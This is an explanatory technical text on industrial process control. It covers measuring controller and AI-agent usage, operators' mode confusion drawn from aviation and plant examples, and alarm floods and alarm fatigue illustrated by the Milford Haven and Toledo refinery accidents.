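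Changes to limits are easy to miss in a log when operators make them gradually. Lowering an upper limit from 120 to 118 °C looks harmless, and so does each of the next four adjustments. Comparing the limits with the original design each month would reveal the trend.

Engineers have proposed several ways to measure the freedom that remains. Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (2008), by two employees of the monitoring company Matrikon, recommends "effective utilization", which is based on how many variables a controller is free to adjust. Engineers can calculate it for each variable and combine the values, giving more weight to important variables. Kern, in Control Engineering, would instead measure how much the controller moves its variables, because results such as temperature or product quality depend on many other things and may improve for reasons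 unrelated to the controller. Kern invented a competing type of multivariable control, so he has a commercial interest, but his argument applies to any type.

Both methods can underrate a controller that is working well. The most profitable operating point is often at a limit, so a good predictive controller may open a valve fully and leave it there. The valve then has no freedom left in one direction and doesn't move. An engineer therefore needs to know whether a variable is at an equipment limit or at a limit an operator has narrowed. Comparing the current limits with the design limits shows this more directly than counting movements.

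The choice of measure also affects behavior. One contributor to ISA's blog suggests using the percentage of loops in normal operation to calculate a process engineer's annual bonus. That would draw attention to loops in manual, but an engineer could also raise the percentage by adding manual to a loop's list of normal modes. Similarly, operators under pressure to keep a predictive controller on could clamp it instead of switching it off. One of Desborough and Miller's criteria for a good measure is that it resists this sort of game-playing.

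### How much automation is really in use?

The best-known survey is Desborough and Miller's. It classified 26,000 PID controllers from a wide range of continuous process industries:

| Class | Share of controllers |
|---|---|
| Open loop | 36% |
| Poor | 10% |
| Fair | 22% |
| Acceptable | 16% |
| Excellent | 16% |

A controller counted as "open loop" if it was in manual or its output was stuck at a limit for more than 30% of the data. The 36% of controllers in this category may therefore include some that were in automatic most of the time. A controller that spent 31% of the period in manual and 69% in automatic would count as open loop, as would one that stayed in automatic but had its valve fully open for a third of the period. AIChE's method would give the second controller a service factor of 100%.

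Some controllers in this class were in their normal mode, such as a bypass controller used only during start-up. But Desborough and Miller say many of those in manual were obsolete or could not be used in automatic because of an operating problem. Elsewhere they put the open-loop share at almost 30% and attribute it to operators' interventions. This lower figure may leave out controllers with stuck outputs, or it may come from a different sample.

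Of the 64% of controllers in the table that were not in the open-loop class, half were only fair or poor, which generally meant that they responded too slowly or made the process oscillate.

Desborough and Miller estimate that as many as 30% of predictive controllers were inoperative and that operators had clamped a similar number until they had almost no effect. Up to 60% could therefore have had little or no effect. These estimates don't come from the survey of 26,000 PID controllers.

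Both authors worked for Honeywell, which sells control systems and had an interest in showing that plants needed better monitoring. The data also date from around 2000, so they are a poor guide to how plants run today.

A newer survey, Nash (2020), *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights*, used data from 116 plants. It found that 14% of controllers spent most of their time outside their normal mode and another 5% were occasionally outside it. Nash contrasts this with a 1993 article in which David Ender, the president of a control company, wrote that plants ran more than 30% of their controllers in manual. Nash accepts that Ender's figure was anecdotal.

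Desborough and Miller's survey and Nash's define the problem too differently to show whether it has halved. A controller in manual 40% of the time would count as open loop in Desborough and Miller's survey but would not be among Nash's 14%. Nash counts a start-up bypass in manual as normal, but Desborough and Miller's method does not. Nash also runs Control Station, a company that sells monitoring software, and the 116 plants were its customers. Plants that pay for such software probably look after their controllers better than average. Control systems have improved since the 1990s, so some of the decline is likely to be real, but these surveys can't show how much.

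In *Closing the Gap Between PID Performance and the Bottom Line*, Bob Rice (2026) of the same company has since described a larger data set, from tens of thousands of loops at nearly 200 plants. Rice doesn't give the share of controllers in each mode, but reports that many loops that staff thought were performing well were saturated, in the wrong mode or failing to follow their setpoints. Rice proposes a single score that combines time in normal mode, time within the designed range and time with acceptable variability. It is modeled on an equipment score that manufacturers calculate by multiplying its components. If we do the same here, a loop at 90% on each of the three measures would score 73%. A single score is easier for a plant manager to follow, but an engineer needs the separate figures to know what to fix.

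For advanced process control, *Oil & Gas Journal*'s *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) gives average uptimes of 86% in a survey cited by Shell and 77% in a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon. Both figures come from a spring 2002 article in the trade magazine *Petroleum Technology Quarterly*, so they are about as old as Desborough and Miller's data. They average the time controllers are switched on, so a clamped controller can count as much as a healthy one. If ten controllers are each on 86% of the time and three of them are fully clamped, average uptime is still 86%, but the ten controllers do useful work only about 60% of the time on average.

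According to the same 2006 article, 25% of predictive control applications fail within months and another 40% within about three years. This seems hard to reconcile with average uptimes of 77% and 86%. Part of the explanation may be that "fail" means a loss of benefits, which can happen while the controller is still on. Plants may also leave abandoned controllers out of their uptime figures. The author, David Shook, worked for Matrikon, which sold monitoring software, and the figures are better for applications with online monitoring.

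University researchers Madihally, Rhinehart and Mayo (2020) repeat a similar claim in *Advanced Process Control Optimum Maintenance*. They cite several articles reporting that, after 18 to 24 months, over half of installations have been removed or perform no better than the plant did before. The researchers name outdated models, one of Boder's reasons, as a major cause. Their figure comes from the cited articles, not a new survey.

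The evidence for widespread underuse is reasonably consistent but mostly old, and much of it comes from companies that sell remedies for it. A plant can get a more reliable answer from its own logs if it records modes and limits for each controller.

### Reporting an AI agent's share of control

"On" is even less informative for an AI agent, because some agents have no control authority. Emerson's *Ovation AI Loop Performance Monitor Agent* describes software that continuously monitors control loops and advises engineers on tuning. Such an agent could have 100% uptime for a month without deciding any setpoints.

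An agent that does have authority may hold it over only part of a plant, as BCOOLER did. Suppose that another agent can adjust ten setpoints, which gives it a possible 240 setpoint-hours in a day. Its figures for that day might be:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The program was running | 24 of 24 hours | 100% |
| The enable switch was on | 22 of 24 hours | 92% |
| The agent controlled at least one setpoint | 18 of 24 hours | 75% |
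| Share of all setpoint-hours under the agent's control | 6 setpoints × 18 hours ÷ 240 | 45% |
| Share in which the limits also left it room to move | 3 setpoints × 18 hours ÷ 240 | 22.5% |

A vendor could truthfully report 100% uptime for this agent, even though it was arguably in charge of less than a quarter of its job. The 84% average that Phaidra reported for its agents at Merck is more informative than uptime because it measures time in control, but it doesn't show how much freedom the agents had during that time.

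There can be good reasons for a low figure. The agent may have lost control of two setpoints because a crew was repairing a pump, and of another because an operator noticed a faulty sensor. If managers treat 100% as the target, operators may hesitate to take control when they should.

The number and causes of the exits also matter. An agent that is in control for 90% of a day is not in control for the other 144 minutes. That could be one planned interruption for maintenance or 72 two-minute dropouts, about one every twenty minutes. The monthly report would show 90% in both cases, but a cooling plant like BCOOLER's takes so long to settle after a handover that 72 dropouts would leave it unsettled all day.

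## Why do operators misjudge which mode is active?

A control system can display and log its modes correctly while the operator still believes that a different one is active. Mode confusion is a person's mistaken belief about which mode is active or what it will do next. It covers three errors:

| Error | Example on the heated tank | What the operator is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the current mode | A colleague left the temperature controller in manual, and the operator thinks it is in automatic | The mode itself |
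| Mispredicting a known mode | The operator knows that the controller has shed to automatic, but not that the agent can return by itself | A rule about how the mode behaves |
| Missing an automatic change | The operator checked the mode at 02:20, and the agent took over again at 02:31 | News of the change |

A larger label on the screen might correct the first error. It wouldn't help with the second, because the operator already knows the mode.

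### From text editors to cockpits

A person makes a mode error by doing something that would be right in one mode while the device is in another. In the text editor vi, for example, pressing "x" types the letter in one mode and deletes a character in another. The psychologist Donald Norman described mode errors in the 1980s, when most research on them concerned simple programs such as word processors.

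Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argue that this account is too narrow for modern automation. A word processor responds only to its user's input, but an aircraft's flight management system can follow a programmed route from takeoff to landing. It also changes mode by itself when it reaches a target or needs to keep the aircraft within safe limits. A pilot can therefore miss a mode change that called for action and make an error by doing nothing.

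One example is the 1990 airliner crash at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude, apparently without realizing that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude entered earlier. Within that range, the selection also switched the automation to a mode that idled the engines and maintained speed by descending steeply. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

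In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The crew had probably mistaken the autopilot's mode, according to *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004). They intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet a minute, but the autopilot was in a mode where "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet a minute.

### What twenty pilots knew

To study such gaps, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown this type in regular service and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as the second pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer recorded what each participant did and said.

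| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Routine work, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern | Fewer than 6 of the 20 had any difficulty |
| Explain how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 left out a necessary step |
| Predict the two main mode indications during takeoff | 5 named both |
| Say at what altitude the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew |
| Disengage the automatic approach mode | 3 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |

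The missing step in the aborted takeoff was disconnecting the autothrottle, which controls engine power. Below 64 knots, it pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back. Sarter and Woods concluded that 65% of the participants didn't understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff. Another 15% could explain its behavior afterwards but had not applied what they knew.

These percentages don't show how often pilots make such errors in flight, because the scenario concentrated on known weak points and participants only described how they would abort the takeoff. Two suggested holding the throttles back by hand, which might have worked. But the contrast with the routine tasks suggests that a pilot can fly for years without meeting the situations that would expose a gap in their knowledge.

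Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees at least once entered a new target, such as an altitude, without activating the mode needed to reach it. Only two of the fourteen experienced pilots did this, once each.

Sarter and Woods also report that when the radio signal that guides the descent to the runway failed, its marker disappeared from an instrument the pilots were looking at. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although the researchers did not time this precisely. Sarter and Woods conclude that removing something from a display may be a poor way to signal a problem. The tank's overview screen could have the same weakness if it marks only abnormal modes. An A would appear when the controller sheds to automatic, but it would disappear when the agent returns.

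### Two diagrams of one controller

A state diagram shows a system's modes and the events that move it between them. The table below sets out two such diagrams for the tank's temperature controller. One describes the real controller, which has three states: agent, local automatic and manual. The engineer has chosen automatic return, so the agent regains control when communication recovers. The other describes an operator's mental model, or idea of how the controller works. It has only two states, "agent in charge" and "operator in charge".

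| Event | Real controller | Operator's mental model |
|---|---|---|
| The host computer stops writing | Agent → local automatic | Agent in charge → operator in charge |
| The host recovers | Local automatic → agent | No change |
| The operator selects manual | Agent or local automatic → manual | Agent in charge → operator in charge |
| The operator requests the agent | Manual → agent | Operator in charge → agent in charge |

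The operator's version is a reasonable simplification. After a switch to manual, the agent really does stay out until somebody requests it, and the operator has assumed that the same is true after a failure. The diagrams disagree only about what happens when the host recovers:

| Time | Event | Real state | State the operator believes | Setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14 | The host stops, and the controller sheds | Local automatic | Operator in charge | 77 °C |
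| 02:20 | The operator enters 80 °C | Local automatic | Operator in charge | 80 °C |
| 02:31 | The host recovers | Agent | Operator in charge | 80 °C |
| 02:36 | The agent writes 77 °C | Agent | Operator in charge | 77 °C |

The operator's setpoint of 80 °C lasts for 16 minutes. The operator's belief about which mode is active becomes false at 02:31, but the setpoint doesn't change for another five minutes because the agent has to start from the value in use. This bumpless transfer protects the process, but it also removes a jump that might have alerted the operator. An operator who later finds the setpoint at 77 °C may suspect a typing mistake and enter 80 °C again, but that value won't last either.

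Bredereke and Lankenau illustrate the same delay with two abstract diagrams, one of the system and one of the user's understanding of it, which lacks one mode. The two diverge after the second input, but the user sees nothing unexpected until after the fourth. By then, the user may find it hard to work out which earlier event caused the surprise.

### Finding the mismatch before an operator does

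Engineers can look for such mismatches in a design before anyone uses it. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, use a list of six risky features from earlier work by Nancy Leveson, a software-safety researcher and one of their co-authors. All six could occur on the tank:

| Risky feature | How it could occur on the tank |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | The screen shows 77 °C but not whether the agent or a person chose it |
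| Inconsistent behavior | The setpoint follows the measurement when the operator selects manual, but not when a bad signal forces the controller into manual |
| Indirect mode change | The agent takes over again when the host recovers |
| Limit on the operator's authority | An interlock's signal continues to set the output after the operator selects manual |
| Unintended side effect | An operator selects manual to test a valve, and the controller overwrites the 80 °C setpoint |
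| Lack of feedback | The faceplate shows the actual mode but not the pending request for the agent |

Rodriguez and colleagues applied the list to a partly invented flight management system. In one case, an aircraft flies too fast during an automatic descent, so the system levels it off until it slows down. The main mode display doesn't change, and the pilot sees only a message that the speed is over the limit, not that the descent has stopped. The researchers suggest adding alerts for "stop descent" and "begin descent", but leave human-factors experts to decide on the right response.

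A list includes only the kinds of problem its compilers thought of. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes using a computer to compare the machine with a mental model in every possible sequence of events. Its example comes from a NASA simulator study of 22 airline crews. One captain had set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and stop there. As the aircraft approached that altitude, the autopilot switched itself to a mode for leveling off smoothly and disarmed altitude capture, the function that would have stopped the climb. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate, which canceled the leveling-off mode and left nothing to stop the climb. The captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and the aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet. The only warning had been that the letters ALT disappeared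 from a small window.

Rushby gives the pilot a simple mental model, in which an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot disarms it. The real autopilot is set to stop the climb if

capture is armed OR the leveling-off mode is active

The program checks whether this condition is true exactly when the mental model predicts it. In 0.24 seconds, it found the sequence that surprised the captain: arming the capture, approaching the altitude, then selecting a climb rate.

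Correcting the design took several attempts. Leveson and a colleague had proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. Rushby checked this change with his program and found that selecting "altitude hold" on the way up would disarm the capture unexpectedly. He reversed that part of the change, then found that pressing the capture button a second time during leveling-off would not cancel the maneuver. After he made the button inactive in that mode, the program found no more problems. An engineer who tested only the original incident would probably have missed the two later problems.

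For the tank, the corresponding check is whether the controller is in its agent state exactly when the operator believes the agent is in charge. The shortest sequence that fails this check has two events, the host stopping and then recovering.

Rushby also models a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture can flip at any moment, and adds a light that shows whether the capture is armed. If the pilot checks the light before every action, none of those actions has a surprising result. This shows that the light provides enough information, but not that a busy pilot would check it each time.

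Bredereke and Lankenau also account for what the user can perceive. In their method, the behavior a person perceives must fit what that person expects, but the expectation may be vague. If an operator knows that the agent could return at any time, a return at 02:31 fits that vague expectation.

They tested this on a powered wheelchair that shares the steering with its user and avoids obstacles. While writing down what the user can see, they realized that the back of the chair swings out when the chair turns, so it may brake for an obstacle behind the user's head, for no reason the user can see. The software then found that the user wrongly believed the wheels would straighten whenever the chair stopped. After several corrections, the software searched about 100,000 states and found no further mismatch.

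That result applies to one user, Lankenau himself. The researchers removed the mismatch about the wheels by correcting his belief, which would not help the next person to use the chair. They also acknowledge that mental models change as people learn and forget, and that people may describe one belief and act on another. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems (2023)* still lists extracting an accurate mental model from an operator as a challenge. One proposal it covers starts with questionnaires and refines the answers into the smallest mental model that would let a person operate the machine safely.

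Even when they use the right mental model, these searches show only that a surprise is possible, not how likely it is. Rushby notes that his method can't detect problems that arise because an operator has too much to attend to or recalls the wrong mental model. Finding such problems requires simulator studies or a broader analysis. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a hazard-analysis method that can cover organizations and safety culture as well as people and software.

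### The lamp at Three Mile Island

The best-known misleading display in an industrial control room concerned a valve rather than a controller's mode. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as intended to reduce pressure but then failed to close, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours. The President's Commission, which conducted the official inquiry, found that the lamp showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, and did not heed other indications that it was open.

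The plant had installed the lamp after the valve stuck open a year earlier. The commission also found serious faults in training and procedures, so the lamp was one cause among several.

Operators can easily make the same mistake with modes. A target mode is a request, like the signal to the valve, and the controller may not have carried it out. The actual mode is better evidence of who has control, but it doesn't show whether the valve has moved. An operator needs a measured valve position or flow for that.

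### How far does the aviation evidence carry over?

At Three Mile Island, control-room staff mistook a command for its result. Well-documented process-plant accidents caused by an operator misreading a controller's mode are hard to find, and most of the detailed evidence comes from aviation. The error is not necessarily rare in plants. Nash's survey found enough controllers outside their normal mode to give operators plenty of opportunities to misjudge one, but neither the survey nor Three Mile Island shows how often they do.

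The mismatch arises in much the same way with the tank's controller and the autopilot. Both change mode without a command from the operator, and the effect of an action depends on a mode the operator may not have checked. A computer search would find the faulty transition in either machine.

The pilots' error rates are a much weaker guide, because the work differs in several ways:

| | Aircraft | Process plant |
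|---|---|---|
| Modes to follow | Those of one aircraft | Often hundreds or thousands of controllers |
| Time to correct an error | Sometimes seconds | Often minutes or hours |
| How long an unusual mode may last | Usually part of one flight | Days or months |
| Who may have changed it | Two pilots or the automation | Several shifts, technicians or the automation |

When a process is slow, an operator has more time to recover from a mode error but may forget the mode change before its effects appear. If a tank takes half an hour to cool noticeably, the operator may no longer connect the fall in temperature with the change. Sarter and Woods similarly note that in aircraft, errors are harder to detect when there is a longer delay between an input and its visible effect, and that a system's state is harder to follow when several people can change it. Plants with three shifts may therefore have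 more trouble than airlines with forgotten modes, and less with surprises that need an immediate response.

Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, argues that process operators and their controllers can come into conflict much as pilots and autopilots do. Wen separates differences in what the operator and the controller observe, how they interpret it, and what they do. If a faulty sensor gives a tank's controller a reading of 80 °C while the operator reads 74 °C on a gauge, their observations differ by 6 °C, and the operator may want more steam when the controller does not call for it. Mode confusion is a difference of interpretation, which Wen admits is hard to measure because nobody can observe the operator's reasoning directly. The paper gives formulas for the probability and severity of a conflict, but no operator data to test them.

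### Fewer modes, clearer changes and a view ahead

The evidence that mode confusion exists is stronger than the evidence for any particular remedy. Sarter and Woods proposed several remedies but did not test them in their study. Rushby tested design changes on a formal model, which can show that a change removes a mismatch but not that people make fewer errors. Bredereke and Lankenau suggested a light to show a wheelchair user when the chair is avoiding an obstacle behind him. Their formal check didn't include the light and instead assumed that the user knew the limits of his own vision.

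The most direct remedy is to have fewer modes and fewer automatic changes between them. If the tank's agent could resume control only at an operator's request, this would remove the mismatch between the controller and the operator's two-state model that caused the trouble. An engineer can confirm this from the diagrams without an experiment. However, the change would add work after every brief network failure. Sarter and Woods note that customers want different functions and that the best method varies with the situation, so designers are under pressure to add modes. Modes that nobody uses are easy to remove, but removing a useful one may just move the work to the operator.

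Where an automatic change has to stay, the system can announce it. Sarter and Woods suggest sound or touch, because a pilot's eyes are already busy. A control-room operator's ears may be busy too, and a tone for every mode change could make the plant's alarms less effective. Sound would be better used for changes that cancel something a person has just done. On the tank, a message could also appear at 02:31: "Agent has resumed control. Your setpoint of 80 °C may change." The slow reactions to the lost radio signal are a reason to display a new message rather than remove an indicator, though they don't show how well the message would work.

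A display of what the automation will do next can help an operator who knows the mode but mispredicts its behavior. Sarter and Woods suggest showing the system's past and predicted behavior together, but warn that this is difficult when future behavior depends on events that haven't happened yet. For the tank, one line would cover the important case: "Automatic; agent returns when host recovers." The operator at 02:20 could then switch off the agent before entering 80 °C, or accept that the new setpoint may be temporary. Of the three remedies, this probably gives the most benefit for the effort in a plant that already has automatic return, because the rule is fixed and the display needs no forecast.

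Training can help when the rule is too complicated for one line. A lecture or manual is not enough, as suggested by the pilots who could explain the autothrottle but failed to apply the explanation. Operators need to practice the unusual transitions, such as a host failure followed by a recovery ten minutes later. Training is a weaker remedy for a bad design, since every new operator needs it and people forget what they rarely use. Bredereke and Lankenau quote Rushby's view that most reported surprises come from automation so poorly designed that "no plausible mental model" could represent it accurately.

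### When an agent varies within one mode

All these remedies depend on the operator being able to predict roughly what the automation will do from the mode's name. That is reasonable for a PID controller, which follows the same formula all day, but an AI agent can change its behavior while the screen still shows "agent". BCOOLER, the learned controller in the commercial cooling trials, by design tried settings with less certain results about 14 times a day. A language-model agent may choose 79 °C in the morning and 76 °C in the afternoon from the same plant data. Engineers may also retrain an agent overnight, so that the operator's experience with it no longer applies.

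Under Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, two states are different modes if the system's future behavior may differ in a way that matters for safety. An agent that is exploring may therefore be in a different mode from one that isn't, even if both have the same label. The definition comes from work on conventional automation, but engineers can apply it to agents by asking whether an operator would supervise the two behaviors differently. If so, the display should distinguish them.

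Bredereke and Lankenau also recommend making a system as deterministic as possible, because a user who faces several possible outcomes has to keep track of them all. If the software must make a choice that the user can't predict, they advise visibly signalling what it chose. For a language-model agent that decides a few times a shift, the signal could be the new setpoint, the main reason for it and the time of the next decision. An agent that acts every ten seconds would produce such messages too fast for an operator to read, so the display would have to show something more stable, such as the range within which the agent is working.

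If that range is too wide, the operator can miss a fault. Suppose the operator expects only that the agent will choose a setpoint between 70 and 85 °C. Any setpoint in that range fits the expectation, so a formal check would find no mode confusion, and the operator would have no reason to question a drift from 78 to 72 °C caused by a fault. A range of 77 to 79 °C during steady operation would make the same drift obvious, provided that the agent can work within it.

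## How do too many alarms weaken supervision?

An operator who understands every mode of a controller can still miss a mode change if the notice arrives among hundreds of alarms. Too many alarms can weaken supervision through alarm fatigue and alarm floods. Alarm fatigue builds up over weeks, as an operator's responses weaken or slow after many alarms that needed no action. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them, which can overwhelm even an alert operator within minutes.

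Alarm fatigue can lead crews to turn alarms off. In January 2018, a gas well being drilled in Oklahoma blew out and killed five workers. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that the drillers had turned off the rig's entire alarm system. According to the safety consultancy exida, the CSB listed the lack of state-based alarming among the contributing factors. State-based alarming adjusts the alarms to what the equipment is doing. Without it, alarms that make sense during drilling may keep sounding while the crew pulls pipe out of the hole.

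On September 20, 2022, a fire at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers after a flood of alarms. One control console averaged 254.5 alarms an hour that day. The day before, it had received 9.5 an hour, which is within the usual guidelines, so there was little earlier sign of alarm fatigue.

### How many alarms can one person handle?

The usual benchmarks come from the American standard ISA-18.2 (current edition 2016), the international standard IEC 62682 (current edition 2022) and Publication 191 (current edition 2024) from EEMUA, an association of companies that own and run industrial equipment. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, all three put the most an operator can manage over the long term at 12 alarms an hour, or two every ten minutes. This figure rests largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the documents.

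An alarm flood is usually defined as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, considers a flood over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

The threshold of ten has some experimental support, although EEMUA published it first. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, describe a study that used video of operators in simulator training to estimate how long it takes to respond to an alarm. The average was about 49 seconds. Other research suggests that people should not be busy for more than 80% of the time available, so each alarm needs

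49 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 61 seconds

or about ten alarms in ten minutes. This is an average, and an alarm with an unclear cause can take much longer. Chemical Engineering warns that an operator can keep up with ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple.

ISA-18.2 recommends that a console spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) points out that this target allows about seven hours of flood a month, all of which could fall on one operator in a single shift. CSB has asked ISA to add targets for individual floods, including their duration and peak rate. CSB's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025-41* (2025) records a May 2025 vote on the status of that request, which remained open.

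### What plants measure

Converting the published figures to alarms per ten minutes makes them easier to compare:

| Source of the figure | Average alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Survey by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, published in 2000 | 5 |
| 37 consoles, about 2001–2003 | 2.3 |
| Toledo console, January 2022 | 0.8 |
| Toledo console, July 2022, during start-up | 5.2 |
| Toledo console, September 20, 2022 | 42.4 |

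The 37 consoles belonged to members of an industry consortium, mostly in North America. Reising and Montgomery found that about a third averaged less than one alarm every ten minutes, which EEMUA rates as very likely acceptable. Consoles with better alarm performance were more likely to have data to contribute, so the industry as a whole probably did worse.

Even in this group, floods were common. On 24 of the 37 consoles, the rate exceeded 100 alarms in ten minutes at least once. Only two never exceeded 20, and Reising and Montgomery couldn't tell whether these were well designed or had simply not had a major upset.

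The Toledo figures are more recent but cover only one console. That console was in flood 0.18% of the time in January 2022, well within the ISA target, and 13% of the time in July. A monthly report for January would not have shown how the alarms would behave when several units failed together.

### Milford Haven, 1994

The standard example of an alarm flood is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. A lightning storm disturbed the plant that morning, and about five hours later some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before the explosion. That is an average of one alarm every 2.4 seconds, or 25 times the flood threshold.

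The operators' displays also misled them. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that a control valve was shut when the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept entering a vessel and could not leave. The control-room graphics gave no proper overview of the process, which made it harder to notice that more was flowing in than out.

The alarm flood was one of several causes. HSE also blamed poor maintenance, a modification the company made without assessing the consequences, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A shorter alarm list would have given the operators more time to question the valve indication, though the indication would still have been wrong.

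### Toledo, 2022

At Toledo, too, liquid flowed into a vessel with a closed outlet. The liquid was naphtha, a light and highly flammable product of crude oil. At 5:41 p.m., a control-room operator opened a valve to relieve a drum that was filling up, sending naphtha to a tower in another unit. The tower filled, and at 6:09 naphtha began spilling through a bypass into a drum that normally held only fuel gas for the refinery's furnaces.

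The gas drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. It had high priority and its own color, but a control-room operator didn't radio the workers outside until six or seven minutes later. The console received 55 alarms in that time. Two workers, both brothers, then tried to drain the drum and released naphtha onto the ground. The vapor ignited at 6:46 and killed them both. The CSB counted 3,712 alarms over the preceding 12 hours, an average of one every 12 seconds.

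The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow from the other unit into the gas drum, which was a clue to where the naphtha was coming from. At 6:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the valve stayed open until almost 20 minutes after the fire started.

### Why most alarms can be false

Real problems probably triggered most of the alarms at Toledo. False alarms can also lead to fatigue, and even an accurate detector can produce many of them.

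Suppose that a detector checks a plant 1,000 times and a fault is present in five of those checks. It detects 95% of faults and raises a false alarm in 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong:

real alarms = 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

false alarms = 995 × 0.05 = 49.75

share of alarms that are real = 4.75 ÷ (4.75 + 49.75) ≈ 9%

About ten out of eleven alarms are false, because healthy checks outnumber faulty ones by 199 to 1. The result depends much more on the false-alarm rate and the number of faults than on how many faults the detector catches:

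| Change | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The detector catches 99% of faults instead of 95% | 9% |
| The false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.5% | 49% |
| Faults are present in 300 of the 1,000 checks, as in a major upset | 89% |

The last row is the most worrying because an operator who has learned over several quiet weeks that an alarm is usually false may still distrust it during an upset, when it is usually right.

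### Ignoring alarms and trusting silence

Researchers distinguish between two responses to an alarm system. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it doesn't. Operators who receive too many false alarms may stop complying, and those whose alarm system has always caught problems may rely on it too much and stop checking the plant.

One of the clearest experiments is a 1995 laboratory study by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton. Students worked on another task while responding to alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most students' response rates roughly matched the percentage of alarms that were genuine. This is understandable when responding takes time from other work, but it means ignoring some real alarms.

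In 2007, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley compared an aid that raised false alarms with one that missed faults. Misses mainly reduced participants' reliance on the aid, and they checked the equipment more themselves. False alarms reduced both reliance on the aid and compliance with its alarms, and harmed overall performance more than misses did.

Similar evidence comes from hospitals. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and reported in 2015 that the nurses responded more slowly when they had received more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. The nurses were caring for real patients, but those with the most alarms may also have been the busiest for other reasons.

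These results make alarm fatigue in control rooms likely, but they don't show how large the effect is there. A nurse may have to walk to another room to check an alarm, whereas a control-room operator can often check a trend on a screen. The consequences of ignoring an alarm also differ.

Toledo shows why the absence of an alarm can be poor evidence that a plant is running normally. A gas detector near the drum passed its alarm limit 16 minutes before the fire. A horn sounded outside, but no alarm appeared in the control room because a configuration error had disabled it. One of the drum's two level instruments also failed to give its highest alarm, because it was calibrated for a denser liquid than naphtha. CSB doesn't say that the operators took the absence of either alarm as reassurance, but they could easily have done so.

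### A simulated flood in 2025

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested how different kinds of support affect people's responses to alarms. They recruited 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analyzed data from 87 of them. Each participant used one of four set-ups and dealt with three faults.

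The first two faults affected the pressure in a methanol tank and produced few alarms. In the first, the automatic pressure control failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the backup was slow to start. The third fault threatened to overheat the reactor and caused an alarm flood. Only a worker outside could repair it, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

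During the alarm flood, participants with prioritized alarms made significantly fewer errors than those without (p = 0.034). They also acknowledged and silenced more alarms. The number of alarms did not differ significantly between the two groups, so prioritization may have helped by making the important ones easier to find. It made no significant difference to errors for the two simpler faults.

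Amazu and colleagues then used two statistical models to estimate each set-up's chance of success in the flood:

| Set-up | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, no alarm prioritization | 22% | 31% |
| Paper procedures, prioritized alarms | 52% | 38% |
| On-screen procedures, prioritized alarms | 36% | 43% |
| On-screen procedures, prioritized alarms and AI advice | 31% | 45% |

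The first set-up came out worst in both models, but the models differed on which was best. The logistic regression appears to treat the set-ups as the numbers 1 to 4, which pushes its estimates towards a steady rise or fall. The Bayesian network can estimate each set-up separately, but from only about 20 people. Direct comparisons found no significant difference in errors between the second and third set-ups, or between the third and fourth. The study therefore supports prioritizing alarms but doesn't show whether paper, screens or AI advice works best during an alarm flood.

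The Bayesian network predicted with 89.5% accuracy whether a participant would succeed, compared with about 72% for guessing "success" every time. The number of alarms was the most informative measure, while how quickly participants first took manual control added no useful information. This doesn't show that alarms caused the errors, because mistakes also set off more alarms. Supervisors might still be able to use a model like this to recognize when an operator needs help.

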